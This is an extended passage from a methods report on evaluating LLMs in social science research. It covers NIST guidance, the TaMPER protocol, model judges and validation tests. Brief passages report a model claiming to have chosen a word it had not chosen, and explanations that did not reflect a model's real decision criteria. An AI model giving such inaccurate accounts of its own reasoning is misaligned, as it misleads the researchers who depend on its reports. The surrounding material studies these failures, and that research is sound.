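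Marks welcomes the flexibility. He has seen technology risk assessments turn into checklists that organisations complete without learning whether they assessed the right risk. The draft warns of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it their target. A rule that every study must reach a kappa of 0.70 could have this effect if researchers dropped posts that were hard to label in order to meet it.

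NIST also runs fixed tests. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a July 2026 programme that tests all models with the same data, metrics and scoring. Developers cannot see the test data, which reduces contamination. The programme began with quantum science, genomics and public safety video, and NIST plans to add language tasks later.

Formal international standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publish jointly on computing. NIST already uses some of their terms. For example, AI 800-2 adapts its definition of robustness from a 2022 ISO/IEC vocabulary. In 2025, NIST released an outline for a "zero draft", an early text for a possible standard on AI testing, and asked for comments by September 12. It was meant to work with both current and future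 ISO/IEC standards, so the ISO/IEC set was still incomplete. Like TEVV-Athlon, NIST's outline starts from an organisation's objectives. A standard based on it would probably tell researchers how to plan a test and let them choose the definition and the pass mark.

### What social scientists can use

The advice on record-keeping needs almost no adaptation. The network tells evaluators to keep every input and output, along with the model version, the company that hosted it, the version of the code and all settings. A researcher who kept these records could answer most of the questions the journal audit found unanswered, including what happened to refusals. She may not be able to publish the full text of people's posts, but she can keep it and release the labels and settings.

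The advice on defining concepts is also sound, though less complete. The network advises evaluators to write a precise definition, state what it excludes and measure any components separately. For offensive posts, evaluators could score insults, threats and profanity separately. Choosing between competing definitions is a question for the social scientist's own field.

She can use AI 800-3 to work out how precisely she knows the model's accuracy, but not how the remaining errors affect her comparison of politics and sport.

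Following all of the guidance would be expensive for a small team, and the network doesn't say which steps evaluators should prioritize when money is short. For a labelling study, the best first steps are probably to write down a definition and hand-code a random sample that isn't used to write the prompt. Repeated runs can come later, since they don't remove systematic errors.

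## The TaMPER protocol for social science research

TaMPER (Task, Model, Prompt, Evaluation and Reporting) is for researchers who use an LLM to study something else, whereas NIST writes for people who test AI systems. Michael Overton, Barrie Robison and Lucas Sheneman of the University of Idaho published it in April 2025 for scholars of public administration, the study of how governments run. They found no evaluation framework that works across diverse tasks, so they proposed one to cover labelling, extraction, summaries and simulated participants.

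### Choosing the task, the model and the prompt

Overton and colleagues start with the LLM's role in the study and whether the researcher fixes the possible answers in advance.

| Role | Fixed answers | Open answers |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Answers a survey | Gives an open-ended interview |
| Coder | Applies set categories | Invents the categories |
| Extractor | Finds a piece of text | Summarises a document |

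The model's role determines what evidence the study needs. If the model simulates a participant, the researcher has to argue that its answers resemble those of real people. If it labels or extracts data, she needs scores such as recall. She also describes the input and the output, and splits complicated tasks into simpler ones.

Surprisingly, the Task stage doesn't require a definition of the concept, so a researcher could complete it without deciding, for example, whether swearing between friends is offensive. The protocol mentions definitions only later, as one kind of background that can go into the prompt.

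For the Model stage, Overton and colleagues suggest trying at least four models from different families on a small sample. They don't accept a leaderboard position as a reason to choose or reject a model. They generally prefer open models because researchers can run them on their own computers, which keeps the model unchanged and sensitive text private. The researcher also sets the temperature, the maximum length of the input and output, and top_p, which excludes unlikely tokens. At a top_p of 0.9, the software draws only from the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to 90%.

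The TaMPER protocol's suggested prompt gives the background first, then the question, the instructions and the output format. The protocol favors one question per call, because one answer can influence the next. It also recommends software that forces the output into a fixed structure, so that a program can easily read the labels.

### Accuracy, precision and quality

Accuracy is closeness to a true value. If the answer is in a document, the researcher can calculate F1. If only human judgements exist, Overton and colleagues advise measuring accuracy as correlation with the human codes. This is weak advice, because consistent overrating does not lower a correlation, as in the study-goals example from the first section. Krippendorff's alpha would be a better default.

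Precision, their word for reliability, has three parts:

- stability, when the same model gets the same prompt again
- consistency, when the same model gets a slightly altered prompt
- inter-rater reliability, when different models get the same prompt

*Prompt Stability Scoring* provides a ready-made procedure for the first two. The researcher labels the same data repeatedly with one prompt, then with several variants, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha for the labels.

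Quality covers what a careful reader would notice without knowing the right answer.

| Group | What to check |
|---|---|
| Linguistic | Whether the text is fluent and coherent |
| Reasoning | Whether the answer follows from the explanation, and whether the explanation is convincing |
| Context | Whether the content is true, relevant and faithful to the source |
| Specificity | Whether it gives real detail or generic statements |
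| Compliance | Whether it follows the requested format and does the task |

Overton and colleagues acknowledge that these criteria have no standard definitions. They matter most for outputs such as summaries, which have no single right answer.

### The eight steps

For every item, the LLM returns a direct response and an explanation. For an offensive post, that might be the label "1" and a sentence identifying the insult. The form of the direct response varies by task, but every task produces an explanation, which is supposed to let TaMPER apply the same quality criteria to all of them. A model judge scores both parts, which raises the question of how far to trust such judges.

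The researcher with 20,000 posts would then follow eight steps, the first five on a sample:

1. Draw a sample, using a power analysis to help choose its size.
2. Run the prompt several times on several models, and do the same with altered versions of the prompt.
3. Score the outputs on all the criteria.
4. Choose a model from the results.
5. Record its scores as benchmarks.
6. Run the chosen model on all 20,000 posts.
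7. Measure stability and quality again, on all the posts or on a second random sample.
8. Compare these results with the benchmarks from step 5.

"Benchmark" here means the researcher's own scores on her sample, not a public test. She also needs human labels for that sample to estimate accuracy in step 2.

The full procedure takes a lot of computing. With 200 sampled posts, four models, three versions of the prompt and five runs of each, step 2 produces 12,000 outputs. Running the chosen model five times on all 20,000 posts produces another 100,000, and asking a judge nine separate questions about one output per post adds 180,000 calls. If she measured stability and quality on a second sample of 500 posts, she would need only 20,000 runs to label every post once, 2,000 repeat runs and 4,500 calls to the judge.

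A more serious problem is that steps 4 and 5 use the same sample. Suppose four models would each label 70% of all the posts correctly. On 100 sampled posts, each score has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so the highest of the four would average nearly 75% if the models' errors were independent. The researcher would pick that model and record a benchmark that is too high. Models share many errors, so the real inflation would probably be smaller, but trying more prompts would increase it. Keeping a separate set for the final score, as the international network advises, avoids the problem.

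Step 8 can't measure accuracy either, because most of the 20,000 posts have no human labels. It can still reveal practical faults, for example if, halfway through the job, the company hosting the model starts cutting off answers.

### Two tasks with city finance reports

Overton and colleagues illustrate the protocol with the annual financial reports that US local governments must prepare. In one task, an LLM reads the city management's discussion and predicts the direction of the local economy. In the other, it extracts the city's original and final budgeted general fund revenue.

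| | Economic outlook | General fund revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Output | One of five ratings, from "decline very likely" to "improvement very likely" | Two dollar amounts |
| Model | Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | Qwen 2.5 (32 billion parameters) |
| Temperature | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Context window | 32,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens |

The example is a template for reporting a study and contains no measured scores. It states that Llama 3.3 was the most accurate model on the first task but gives no accuracy figure. The listed access dates, in June and July 2024, are before either model was released. The example therefore provides no evidence that the protocol improves research.

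It does show why detailed reporting is useful. A window of 2,000 tokens holds roughly 1,500 English words, including the prompt. If the relevant part of a report didn't fit, the LLM may never have received the table with the revenue figures. Overton and colleagues want researchers to report the lengths of their inputs, which would let readers check whether each report's relevant part fitted.

The template also contains an inconsistency that could affect results. The prompt's instructions put the explanation before the rating, as the paper recommends, but the output structure lists the rating first. An LLM writes one token at a time, so an explanation written after the rating can't influence it. Software that enforces an output structure often fills in the fields in the listed order, so it could make the LLM give the rating first despite the prompt.

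### Treating the model as a measuring instrument

Overton developed the protocol further in an online talk, *Evaluating LLMs for Credible and Rigorous Social Science Research*, on April 29, 2026. In its announcement, the host, the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC, 2026), objects that findings routinely rest on a single run of a single prompt.

Overton thinks researchers usually treat an LLM either as ordinary software or as a human coder, and that both comparisons mislead. LLMs often return different outputs for the same input, which ordinary software should not do. Unlike a human coder choosing from a codebook, an LLM can express the same answer in a huge number of ways, and its training can make it overconfident. He proposes treating the LLM as a measuring instrument and borrows from metrology, the science of measurement, where a result is a best estimate plus or minus an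 uncertainty. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise finds little metrology in AI evaluation.

In the earlier example of two prompt wordings, the share of offensive posts averaged 12% with one wording and 9% with the other, while the true figure was 10%. An estimate in Overton's form could look like this:

- best estimate: (12 + 9) / 2 = 10.5%
- uncertainty from wording: 2.1 / √2 = 1.5 points, where 2.1 is the standard deviation of the two averages
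- uncertainty from random variation over eight runs: about 0.3 points
- combined uncertainty: √(1.5² + 0.3²), or about 1.5 points

Doubling the combined uncertainty, as is common, gives 10.5% ± 3 points. This range is very rough because two wordings are far too few to estimate the spread well. But it includes the true value, unlike the narrow interval from 100 runs of the first wording.

The ± covers only the sources of error that the researcher varied. If both wordings lead the model to count friendly swearing as offensive, the estimate will be too high and the ± won't reflect it. To correct for this, she would have to calibrate the instrument against human labels. The model's stated confidence isn't a safe substitute for those labels. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) found that when researchers filter their data by this confidence,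 errors in it can materially change regression estimates.

Overton also replaces "validity" with "accuracy", which covers only part of what validity means. Accuracy is agreement with a reference value and is closest to convergent validity, one of the seven types described in the first section. He turns to metrology because its methods can give a plausible range even when no true score exists. But an estimate that 7.5% to 13.5% of posts are offensive still means little if nobody has defined "offensive".

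The talk also orders the checks, with compliance first, then accuracy, then precision, then the remaining quality criteria. The 2025 paper had listed compliance among the quality criteria. The new order makes sense, because a researcher can't score a label that her program can't read, and a stable label isn't much use if it is wrong.

### Stance towards Amazon's second headquarters

Overton demonstrates the order with tweets about Amazon's search for a second headquarters (HQ2). Four models labelled each tweet as supportive, neutral, unsupportive or not about Amazon. He compared an established prompt, which was short and did not define stance, with a revised prompt that defined it and gave numbered instructions. He measured precision over five runs.

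| Model | Accuracy, established prompt | Accuracy, revised prompt | Alpha, established prompt | Alpha, revised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command A | 55.19% | 72.78% | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| GPT OSS | 70.61% | 70.04% | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Phi 4 | 45.59% | 47.58% | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Qwen 3 | 68.58% | 70.02% | 0.74 | 0.83 |

The models differed in accuracy but barely in compliance, which was at least 99.98% in every case. Command A's accuracy rose 17.6 points with the revised prompt, while no other model's changed by more than 2. Anyone who compared the models using only the established prompt would have rejected Command A, which was the most accurate model with the revised prompt.

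Overton says that precision then broke a tie in Command A's favour. This fits the comparison with GPT OSS and Qwen 3, which were within three points of Command A under the revised prompt but gave less consistent labels. Command A's two prompts differed too much in accuracy to be tied.

Phi 4 shows why accuracy should come before precision. With the revised prompt, its runs agreed with each other 92% of the time, but fewer than half its labels were correct.

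The prompts differed in several ways, so the table doesn't show what helped Command A. The fourth category may have helped. Under the established prompt, a complaint about a late Amazon delivery doesn't clearly fit any category, because it is about Amazon but not about the headquarters. Under the revised prompt, the model should label every tweet that isn't about the headquarters "Not about Amazon". If the data contained many such tweets, this clarification could explain much of the gain, and Overton would have changed the task as well as the wording.

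The table doesn't report how many tweets fell into each category, how well the model did on each category or how often human coders agreed. A researcher would need this information before using the labels. If 70% of the tweets were supportive, for example, a model that called every tweet supportive would match the accuracy of GPT OSS and Qwen 3. The figures also have no margins of error, even though the talk is about stating uncertainty.

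### What explanations are worth

TaMPER relies heavily on explanations, and Overton and colleagues argue that asking a model for them also improves its answers. Their evidence includes a prompt experiment by Atreja's team, but in that experiment asking for explanations helped one model and hurt another on the same film reviews. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) also warns that asking for explanations can hurt performance. Researchers should therefore test their prompts with and without the request for an explanation.

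An explanation may also fail to show how the model reached its answer. An example from Overton's talk illustrates this, although he uses it to make a broader point about verification. He asked Claude to play Twenty Questions, and it replied that it had picked something. He then split the conversation into two copies and had it reveal the word in each. One copy gave "lighthouse" and the other "kangaroo", so Claude probably hadn't chosen a word when it said it had.

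Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much explanations reveal. In one task, a model reads a patient's description, predicts whether the patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model then guesses what the first will answer for a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. If the explanation reflects the first model's real criteria, the second guess should be better. The score is

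gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the accuracy of the guesses from 80% to 86%, for example, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20 = 30%. Across seven datasets, the gains for 18 models ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations were also more informative than those from other models that gave the same answer. This suggests that models have some knowledge of their own criteria.

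But 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five guessing models to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, explaining that it was avoiding active intervention. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men.

Their tasks were yes-or-no decisions, mostly about structured records, so the percentages may not apply to social media posts. But the researcher can still use the method. If the LLM cites a particular insult as the reason a post is offensive, she can remove the insult and check whether the label changes.

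A model can also predict labels accurately but explain them poorly. In *Typological Feature Prediction with Large Language Models* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B predicted features of the world's languages with an F1 of 0.915, but annotators found that 20.9% of its explanations contradicted the evidence in the prompt. The annotators agreed only moderately about what counted as a contradiction (a kappa of 0.415), so the figure is approximate. A judge that scored answers by these explanations might mark down many correct ones.

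Explanations can be useful even if they aren't faithful. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) used 30,300 labels that four LLMs had given to classroom dialogue. They trained a simple classifier to predict from the words of an explanation whether the label was correct, and it reached an F1 of 0.83. Explanations of wrong labels were longer and used many more words such as "might" and "could". The score may be somewhat too high, because they appear to have split the labels at random, which could put explanations of the same remark in both the training and the test data. The method also needs a large set of human labels. But a researcher with only a small sample could check whether hedged explanations tend to accompany mistakes in her data and, if they do, first read the posts whose explanations are hedged.

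She should hide the explanations from her human coders until they have chosen their own labels. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that LLM-written explanations sway people's judgements of how plausible an answer is.

### When models make the same mistakes

Overton and colleagues reasonably count agreement between models as a form of precision, but in the revenue task they also use it to find errors. Two models extract the figures from every report, and the researchers review the reports on which the models disagree, along with any outliers.

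Suppose there are 1,000 cities and each model is wrong about 50 of them. If the errors are independent, both models will be wrong about only two or three of the same cities on average, and they may give different wrong figures for those. The review would catch nearly all the errors. But if both models report the original budget as the final one for the same 30 cities, the researchers will probably miss those errors, because the models agree and the figures look plausible.

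Language models often make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how 71 models answered HELM's multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company.

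Trying models from different families, as TaMPER advises, may therefore provide less independence than it seems to. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough estimates of unknown quantities. Repeated answers from one model varied independently around that model's average, so averaging more runs would reduce this variation. But different models' average errors on the same question had a correlation of about 0.65 in analyses that limited the influence of extreme values. Unlike in Kim and colleagues' data, models from the same family were no more alike than others.

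The same problem affects social science labels. In *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration*, Kostikova, Pütz and colleagues (2025) had LLMs sort statements about migrants into types of solidarity and anti-solidarity. The best models matched human labels about as well as the human coders matched each other, but their errors overlapped so much that combining the models helped little. The uncorrected labels overstated how often solidarity was based on group membership, whereas compassion was the most common type in the human labels. Kostikova and colleagues needed human labels and a statistical correction to recover that pattern.

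In the revenue task, researchers could catch some shared errors by also checking a random sample of the cities where the models agree. If they checked 100 and found three mistakes, they would know the agreed figures have a problem, and probably what kind.

### A non-significant difference between sample and full dataset

At step 8, the finance example treats the sample and the full dataset as similar because a statistical test found no significant difference between them. But such tests often miss real differences when samples are small.

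Suppose the LLM repeats its label on a second run for 90 of 100 sampled posts, but for only 85% of all 20,000. The p-value for this difference is about 0.16, so by the template's reasoning, the two rates would be similar. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 11 points, so the data are compatible with either no drop in stability or a large one.

To show that the two rates are close enough, the researcher would first have to decide how large a difference matters. If she chose 3 points, a standard equivalence test would require the 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie between −3 and 3. With 100 posts, the interval extends about 5 points on each side, so she couldn't pass even if the two rates were identical. She would need at least 270 posts, and more if the rates differed.

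Very large samples cause the opposite problem, because even trivial differences become statistically significant. It is therefore better to report the difference and its interval than just "similar" or "different".

### Good quality scores for the wrong measurement

Overton and colleagues suggest that when no true answer exists, quality scores can support "reasonable assumptions about the validity of the output". In the economic outlook task, those scores could be misleading. The LLM reads a discussion written by each city's management, and managers may prefer to sound optimistic, so its ratings could reflect the tone of the discussion rather than the condition of the economy. Even then, its explanations could be fluent, relevant and faithful to the text, its ratings could stay the same from run to run, and other models could agree with them.

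Whether the accuracy check reveals this depends on the reference values, which the finance example doesn't specify. If experts supplied them after reading the same discussions, they might also have responded to the tone. The following year's employment or tax revenue would be a better test, since the LLM's task is to forecast. The researchers could also check how the LLM rated cheerful discussions from cities whose economies then declined.

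The economists Ludwig and Mullainathan take a firmer position than Overton and colleagues, holding that researchers cannot assess possible errors in an LLM's output without a validation sample. Quality scores also depend on how the researcher prompts the judge. In Overton's talk, adding three lines of instructions to be harsh to the judge's prompt lowered the average coherence score for the same outputs from 4.87 to 4.21 out of 5.

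Quality scores could still help a researcher choose which outputs a human should check. With the harsh prompt, correct labels received higher scores than incorrect ones for three of the four models. However, Overton could discover this pattern only because he already had reference labels. In his 2026 talk, he emphasizes hand-coding more than the original paper did, and he recommends combining a hand-coded sample with the LLM's labels to get valid confidence intervals.

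### Uses of TaMPER so far

Independent researchers don't seem to have published any tests of TaMPER. Osorio's TTAMRE is a separate reporting standard for political science, and its abstract doesn't mention TaMPER.

The clearest case of wider use comes from AI4RA, a University of Idaho project for staff who manage research grants. In *Introducing the TaMPER Framework*, Overton, Robison and colleagues recommend the protocol to these staff, so this is not independent evidence. AI4RA's *A Practical Guide to Using AI in Research Administration* (2025) replaces the eight steps with checks that depend on the risk. Staff need only glance over a routine email, but should compare extracted deadlines with the source line by line. An expert has to approve any analysis of a grant agreement's compliance risks. Staff check stability by running the prompt two or three times.

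This is more practical for someone with a single contract, who can read it, than for a study of 20,000 posts. AI4RA also lets staff check less often once a task has a good record, which is reasonable only while the model, prompt and document type stay the same.

A proper test of TaMPER could give several research teams the same posts and the same question, with only half the teams using the protocol. Human coders would label all the posts, so the organisers could compare each team's conclusion with the one drawn from the human labels. The HQ2 results show that comparing models and prompts on labelled data can greatly improve accuracy. But a team could do that without TaMPER, so the results don't show how much the explanations, the quality scores or the comparison in step 8 would add.

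## Scoring open-ended text with model judges and human readers

TaMPER uses a model judge to score explanations and other open-ended text. Such text is the hardest kind of output to evaluate under one protocol, because very different answers can be equally good. For example, if a researcher has an LLM summarise 200 interviews with nurses, one summary of an interview might follow the order of the conversation while another groups the nurse's remarks by topic, and both could be useful.

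Which text is better depends on who reads it and why. A hospital manager may want a list of staffing problems, while a historian may want a nurse's own words. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) offers 45 questions for people who design model judges, and it puts the purpose and audience of the evaluation before the choice of model and prompt.

Human evaluation isn't standardised either. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examined 284 language-technology papers in which people evaluated long texts. Only about half included the readers' guidelines or justified the choice of qualities to rate, and very few reported statistical confidence. When a paper reports that a model judge agrees with humans, readers may not be able to tell what the humans were asked to do.

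### From rubric to score

To have a model judge score her summaries for faithfulness to the interviews, the researcher would:

1. Write a rubric. A summary might get 5 if the interview supports every claim, 3 if one minor claim has no support, and 1 if the summary misstates the nurse's main point.
2. Put the rubric, the interview, the summary and the required answer format into a prompt.
3. Have the LLM give its reasons and a score, which a program then extracts.
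4. Repeat the call several times and take the median.

This procedure is a rating. The other common formats are pairwise choice and comparison with a reference.

| Format | What the judge receives | What it returns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | One summary and a rubric | A score, such as 4 out of 5 | The score depends on how strict the prompt is |
| Pairwise choice | Two summaries of one interview | The better one | The order can affect the choice, and both may be poor |
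| Comparison with a reference | A summary and an expert's version | A score or a verdict | A good summary may lose points for being different |

In tests for *RAVEL* (2026), a good reference improved the judge's agreement with human preferences more than any other part of the set-up. But somebody has to write the references, and having experts write 200 summaries would remove most of the reason for using an LLM.

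A detailed rubric doesn't guarantee strict scoring. In *Long-Form Tasks*, an early example from the UK's AI Security Institute, Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink had 2024 models write instructions for genetically modifying petunias. A model judge worked its way up a scale from 0 to 10 and stopped at the first level whose requirements the answer failed to meet. A score of 5 or more meant the plan was feasible. When experts regraded a small sample of the "feasible" plans with the same rubric, they lowered the scores of more than 70%. The rubric required each plan to name the exact DNA carrier, but the judge tended to accept a generic one. Taking the median of ten scores per plan did not prevent this leniency.

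### How three added lines changed the scores

In the harsh-judge test mentioned earlier from Overton's talk, the judge (GPT OSS 120B) answered nine questions about 400 outputs from each of four models, with and without the three added lines. With the lines, average scores fell by about 0.65 points for coherence, 0.26 for plausibility and 0.22 for fluency. Relevance stayed at 5.00.

The outputs were identical, so the drop came entirely from the prompt. If one team reports a coherence score of 4.6 for its summaries and another reports 4.3, the second team may have used a stricter judge. No fixed correction would make the two scores comparable, because the added lines affected some criteria much more than others.

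Scores from the same judge with the same prompt are easier to compare, since a strict prompt lowers every model's scores, though not equally. Overton's figures imply that the overall average fell by about 0.25 points for GPT OSS outputs and 0.15 for Command A outputs. If GPT OSS had led by 0.05 points with the original prompt, it would have trailed by 0.05 with the harsh one. The researcher can therefore report that one model's summaries scored higher than another's under a particular prompt, but she needs human scores to say that either set is good.

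The strictness of the rubric also affects judges that give verdicts instead of scores. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), replacing a strict rubric with a lenient one changed between 32% and 71% of the verdicts, depending on the judge. At least 99% of the changes were from "unsafe" to "safe", so the judges were following the rubric. It is more worrying when a verdict reverses because the same instruction was phrased differently. *JudgeSense* (2026) points out that this can happen on individual items even when a judge's verdicts correlate well with people's overall.

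The judge can also change during a long project. *Who Drifted* (2026) simulates this with a stricter prompt and with a switch to a smaller model. A researcher could mistake the effect of either for a change in the texts. She can guard against this by rescoring the same 50 summaries from time to time.

Design choices matter less when the judgement is simple. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models rate the sentiment and toxicity of short sentences, using different prompts and scales. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average bias relative to human ratings was only 0.11 points, but changing the scale alone could shift the bias by up to 0.93 points. Judges tended to overrate toxicity on a scale from −3 to 3, probably because zero suggests "neutral" rather than "moderately toxic".

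The same models also checked 600 answers to difficult exam questions against the correct answers, and were right 96.5% of the time on average. This figure is partly circular, because the judges' own majority vote determined the right verdict for 553 of the 600 answers. Judges with similar accuracy made different kinds of mistakes. The share of errors that were too lenient differed by up to 56 percentage points between models. Suppose two judges check the same summaries for invented claims and each makes 24 errors. One misses 20 summaries with inventions and raises 4 false alarms, and the other does the reverse. Their accuracy is equal, but the first would flag 32 fewer summaries.

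### Agreement with human experts

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a 2023 study of general chat in which strong model judges matched human preferences more than 80% of the time. Results for expert judgements are more mixed.

Model judges do well on some narrow questions. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a model judge decided, among other tasks, whether a model's output matched a published formula. Five experts relabelled a sample without seeing the judge's decisions. On all three kinds of judgement, the judge agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

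Broader qualities are harder to score. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three people and three model judges score legal reasoning about human rights cases. On comprehensiveness, the model judges agreed with each other more than the people did, with an alpha of 0.41 against 0.09. Each model judge's correlation with the average human score was between 0.16 and 0.33. The paper concludes that the model judges share a pattern of judgement that differs from that of humans.

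That may be right, but the average of three inconsistent scores is a poor target. If the human disagreement were random noise, the average would have a reliability of about (3 × 0.09) / (1 + 2 × 0.09) = 0.23, and even a perfect judge would reach a correlation of only √0.23, or about 0.48. The ranking of the three set-ups was much more stable than the scores. All three people gave the same order, which also held from judge to judge.

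Asking experts to review a model judge's scores is a weaker check than having them relabel the outputs blind, because seeing the scores first could sway them. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026), two specialists rated how far they agreed with the judge's scores, and endorsed 74% and 71% of them. The specialists largely agreed with each other about whether the scores were valid (a kappa of 0.79), but hardly at all about the quality of the judge's explanations (0.12).

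Judges also have known biases. They can favour the answer shown first, longer answers, and text they wrote themselves. Showing each pair of answers in both orders reveals the order bias, and using a judge from a different model family may reduce the bias towards its own text. A panel of small judges can match human ratings more closely than one large judge, although different models often make the same errors. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) recommends validating a judge separately for each language.

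Most researchers who use model judges don't validate them. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite an analysis of text-generation research in which fewer than 8% of the studies with a model judge explicitly checked it against human judgement. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026), a review of research on how well models express uncertainty, found such checks in 14 of 61 papers (23%).

### When a judge may replace a human reader

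Even researchers who validate a judge need to know how much agreement is enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, answer this by comparing the LLM with individual people. At least three people rate the same 50 to 100 texts. The test leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the LLM's ratings or that person's are closer to the others' ratings. The LLM passes if, for at least half of the people, it does better than the person left out or only slightly worse, a margin allowed because the LLM costs less.

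The six models tested are now old. With only instructions, none passed on SummEval, a well-known set of summary ratings. Two passed when the prompt also included four scored examples. In separate tests of each quality, most models passed on coherence and relevance but failed on fluency and factual consistency. Researchers should therefore test a model judge on each criterion they plan to use.

The requirement that everyone rate the same texts is often impractical. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, remove it. Suppose 100 summaries each have at least three human ratings, possibly from different people. The test works like this:

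1. Draw 100 summaries at random, allowing repeats, and three human ratings for each.
2. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the human ratings.
3. Replace one of the three ratings of each summary with the LLM's, and calculate alpha again.
4. Repeat these steps several hundred times.

The LLM passes if, in at least 95% of the repeats, alpha falls by less than a set margin. By default, the margin is 10% of the human disagreement:

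margin = 0.1 × (1 − alpha)

If the human alpha is 0.60, the margin is 0.04, so the LLM can lower alpha to just above 0.56.

Across 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, 18 LLMs passed the test in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairs. Using the best prompt for each pair raised the number to 95, but this figure is optimistic because the team chose the prompts on the test data. The dataset mattered most. Every model passed on one set of restaurant reviews, and none passed on four others, including a dataset on persuasion and one on hate speech.

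A pass means only that the LLM is about as good as the people it was compared with. The test won't detect mistakes that the LLM and the people share. It is also too easy to pass when the people barely agree. In simulations, even random answers could pass when the human alpha was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when the human alpha is at least 0.2.

### When disagreement between readers is information

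These tests give an LLM a higher score when it agrees with a group. Some scholars, including Aroyo and Welty in a 2015 essay on the myths of human annotation, hold that disagreement within the group can also be informative. Suppose ten people judge whether a summary of a nurse's interview is fair. Six say yes, but the other four, all former nurses, say it leaves out her main complaint. A majority vote would record the summary as fair and discard the former nurses' objection, the most useful response of the ten.

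There is good evidence that readers' backgrounds affect how they label text. Chehbouni and colleagues describe research in which people familiar with gang activity and people unfamiliar with it disagreed strongly about how to label posts from marginalised communities. They also cite a study showing that annotators' demographics can influence labels for hate speech.

An LLM can match human raters as a whole but fail to match some groups of them. Omar and colleagues tested this with conversations that people from 13 overlapping demographic groups had rated for safety. Four LLMs passed when the test pooled all the ratings, but only Gemma-3-12B passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx raters. Omar and colleagues also offer a version of the test in which an LLM fails if it raises agreement too much, because that would hide real differences between people.

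A reader could sometimes defend more than one score for the same text. A summary that leaves out a minor complaint might deserve a 3 or a 4, but most rating forms accept only one answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) found that the model judges selected by common validation methods performed 34% worse than those selected by a method that allowed for several correct ratings.

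Some disagreement between readers is uninformative because they get tired, misread instructions or interpret a vague rubric differently. *NLG Evaluation* (2026) warns that paid online raters may even have an LLM do the task for them. To look for a real difference in perspective, the researcher can check whether readers give the same answer a week later, can point to the passage behind it and tend to agree with people of similar backgrounds. If so, training them until they all give the same score would destroy information.

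This is another reason not to set a universal minimum for agreement, since a minimum would encourage researchers to recruit readers who think alike. If researchers published every reader's score, with relevant background where privacy allows, others could see whether a low alpha reflects carelessness or real disagreement among readers. They could also see whose judgement the model judge is imitating.

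### Testing the judge with damaged texts

Human ratings are expensive, so Dejl and Pearson (2026) offer a cheaper preliminary check in *EvalSense*. EvalSense is free software from NHS England, which runs the country's health service. Users answer questions in its online guide about their task, its risks and what they need from an evaluation. The guide then suggests methods and lists any risks those methods don't cover.

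The software can also test the scoring methods on the user's own material. An LLM produces three kinds of rewrite for each text: one that rephrases it without changing the meaning, one that makes small changes to the content, and one that changes the meaning substantially. A good scoring method should give lower scores as the meaning moves further from the original.

Dejl and Pearson tried this on LLM-written clinical notes from 120 conversations between doctors and patients. The scores of six model judges correlated with the amount of damage at 0.92 to 0.999. The correlations were only 0.05 to 0.32 for ROUGE and BLEU, older metrics that count words and phrases shared with a reference text. Such metrics penalise harmless rephrasing and can miss a single changed word, such as "left" for "right", that makes a note dangerous.

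The test is good for ruling out a bad method, but passing it doesn't show that a judge can rank models reliably. Two judges with near-perfect results still disagreed about which LLM wrote the best notes. With the same detailed prompt, a judge based on Llama 3.1 ranked Qwen3 8B first of six models, and one based on Gemma 3 ranked it fifth. The Gemma judge ranked a Gemma model first, and the Qwen judge ranked a Qwen model first. These judges may be biased toward their own family's writing, although the Llama judge ranked the Llama model last. Detecting large changes in one note is easier than comparing two competent notes by different models.

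The researcher could make the test harder by introducing the errors she worries about most into her summaries. She might attribute a manager's opinion to the nurse or remove a complaint, then see whether the judge lowers the score. Thirty such summaries would be enough to detect a judge that usually misses these errors.

### Splitting an interpretation into checkable parts

Sanaei and Rajabzadeh (2025), in *Depth and Autonomy*, try to reduce how much text anyone has to judge as a whole. They classify uses of LLMs in qualitative research by interpretive depth and autonomy. Interpretive depth is how far a task goes beyond what the text states, from extracting a date to building a theory. Autonomy is how many important decisions the researcher leaves to the LLM. They accept deep interpretation as long as autonomy stays low, and compare the LLM to a capable second-year student who needs clear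 instructions and regular supervision.

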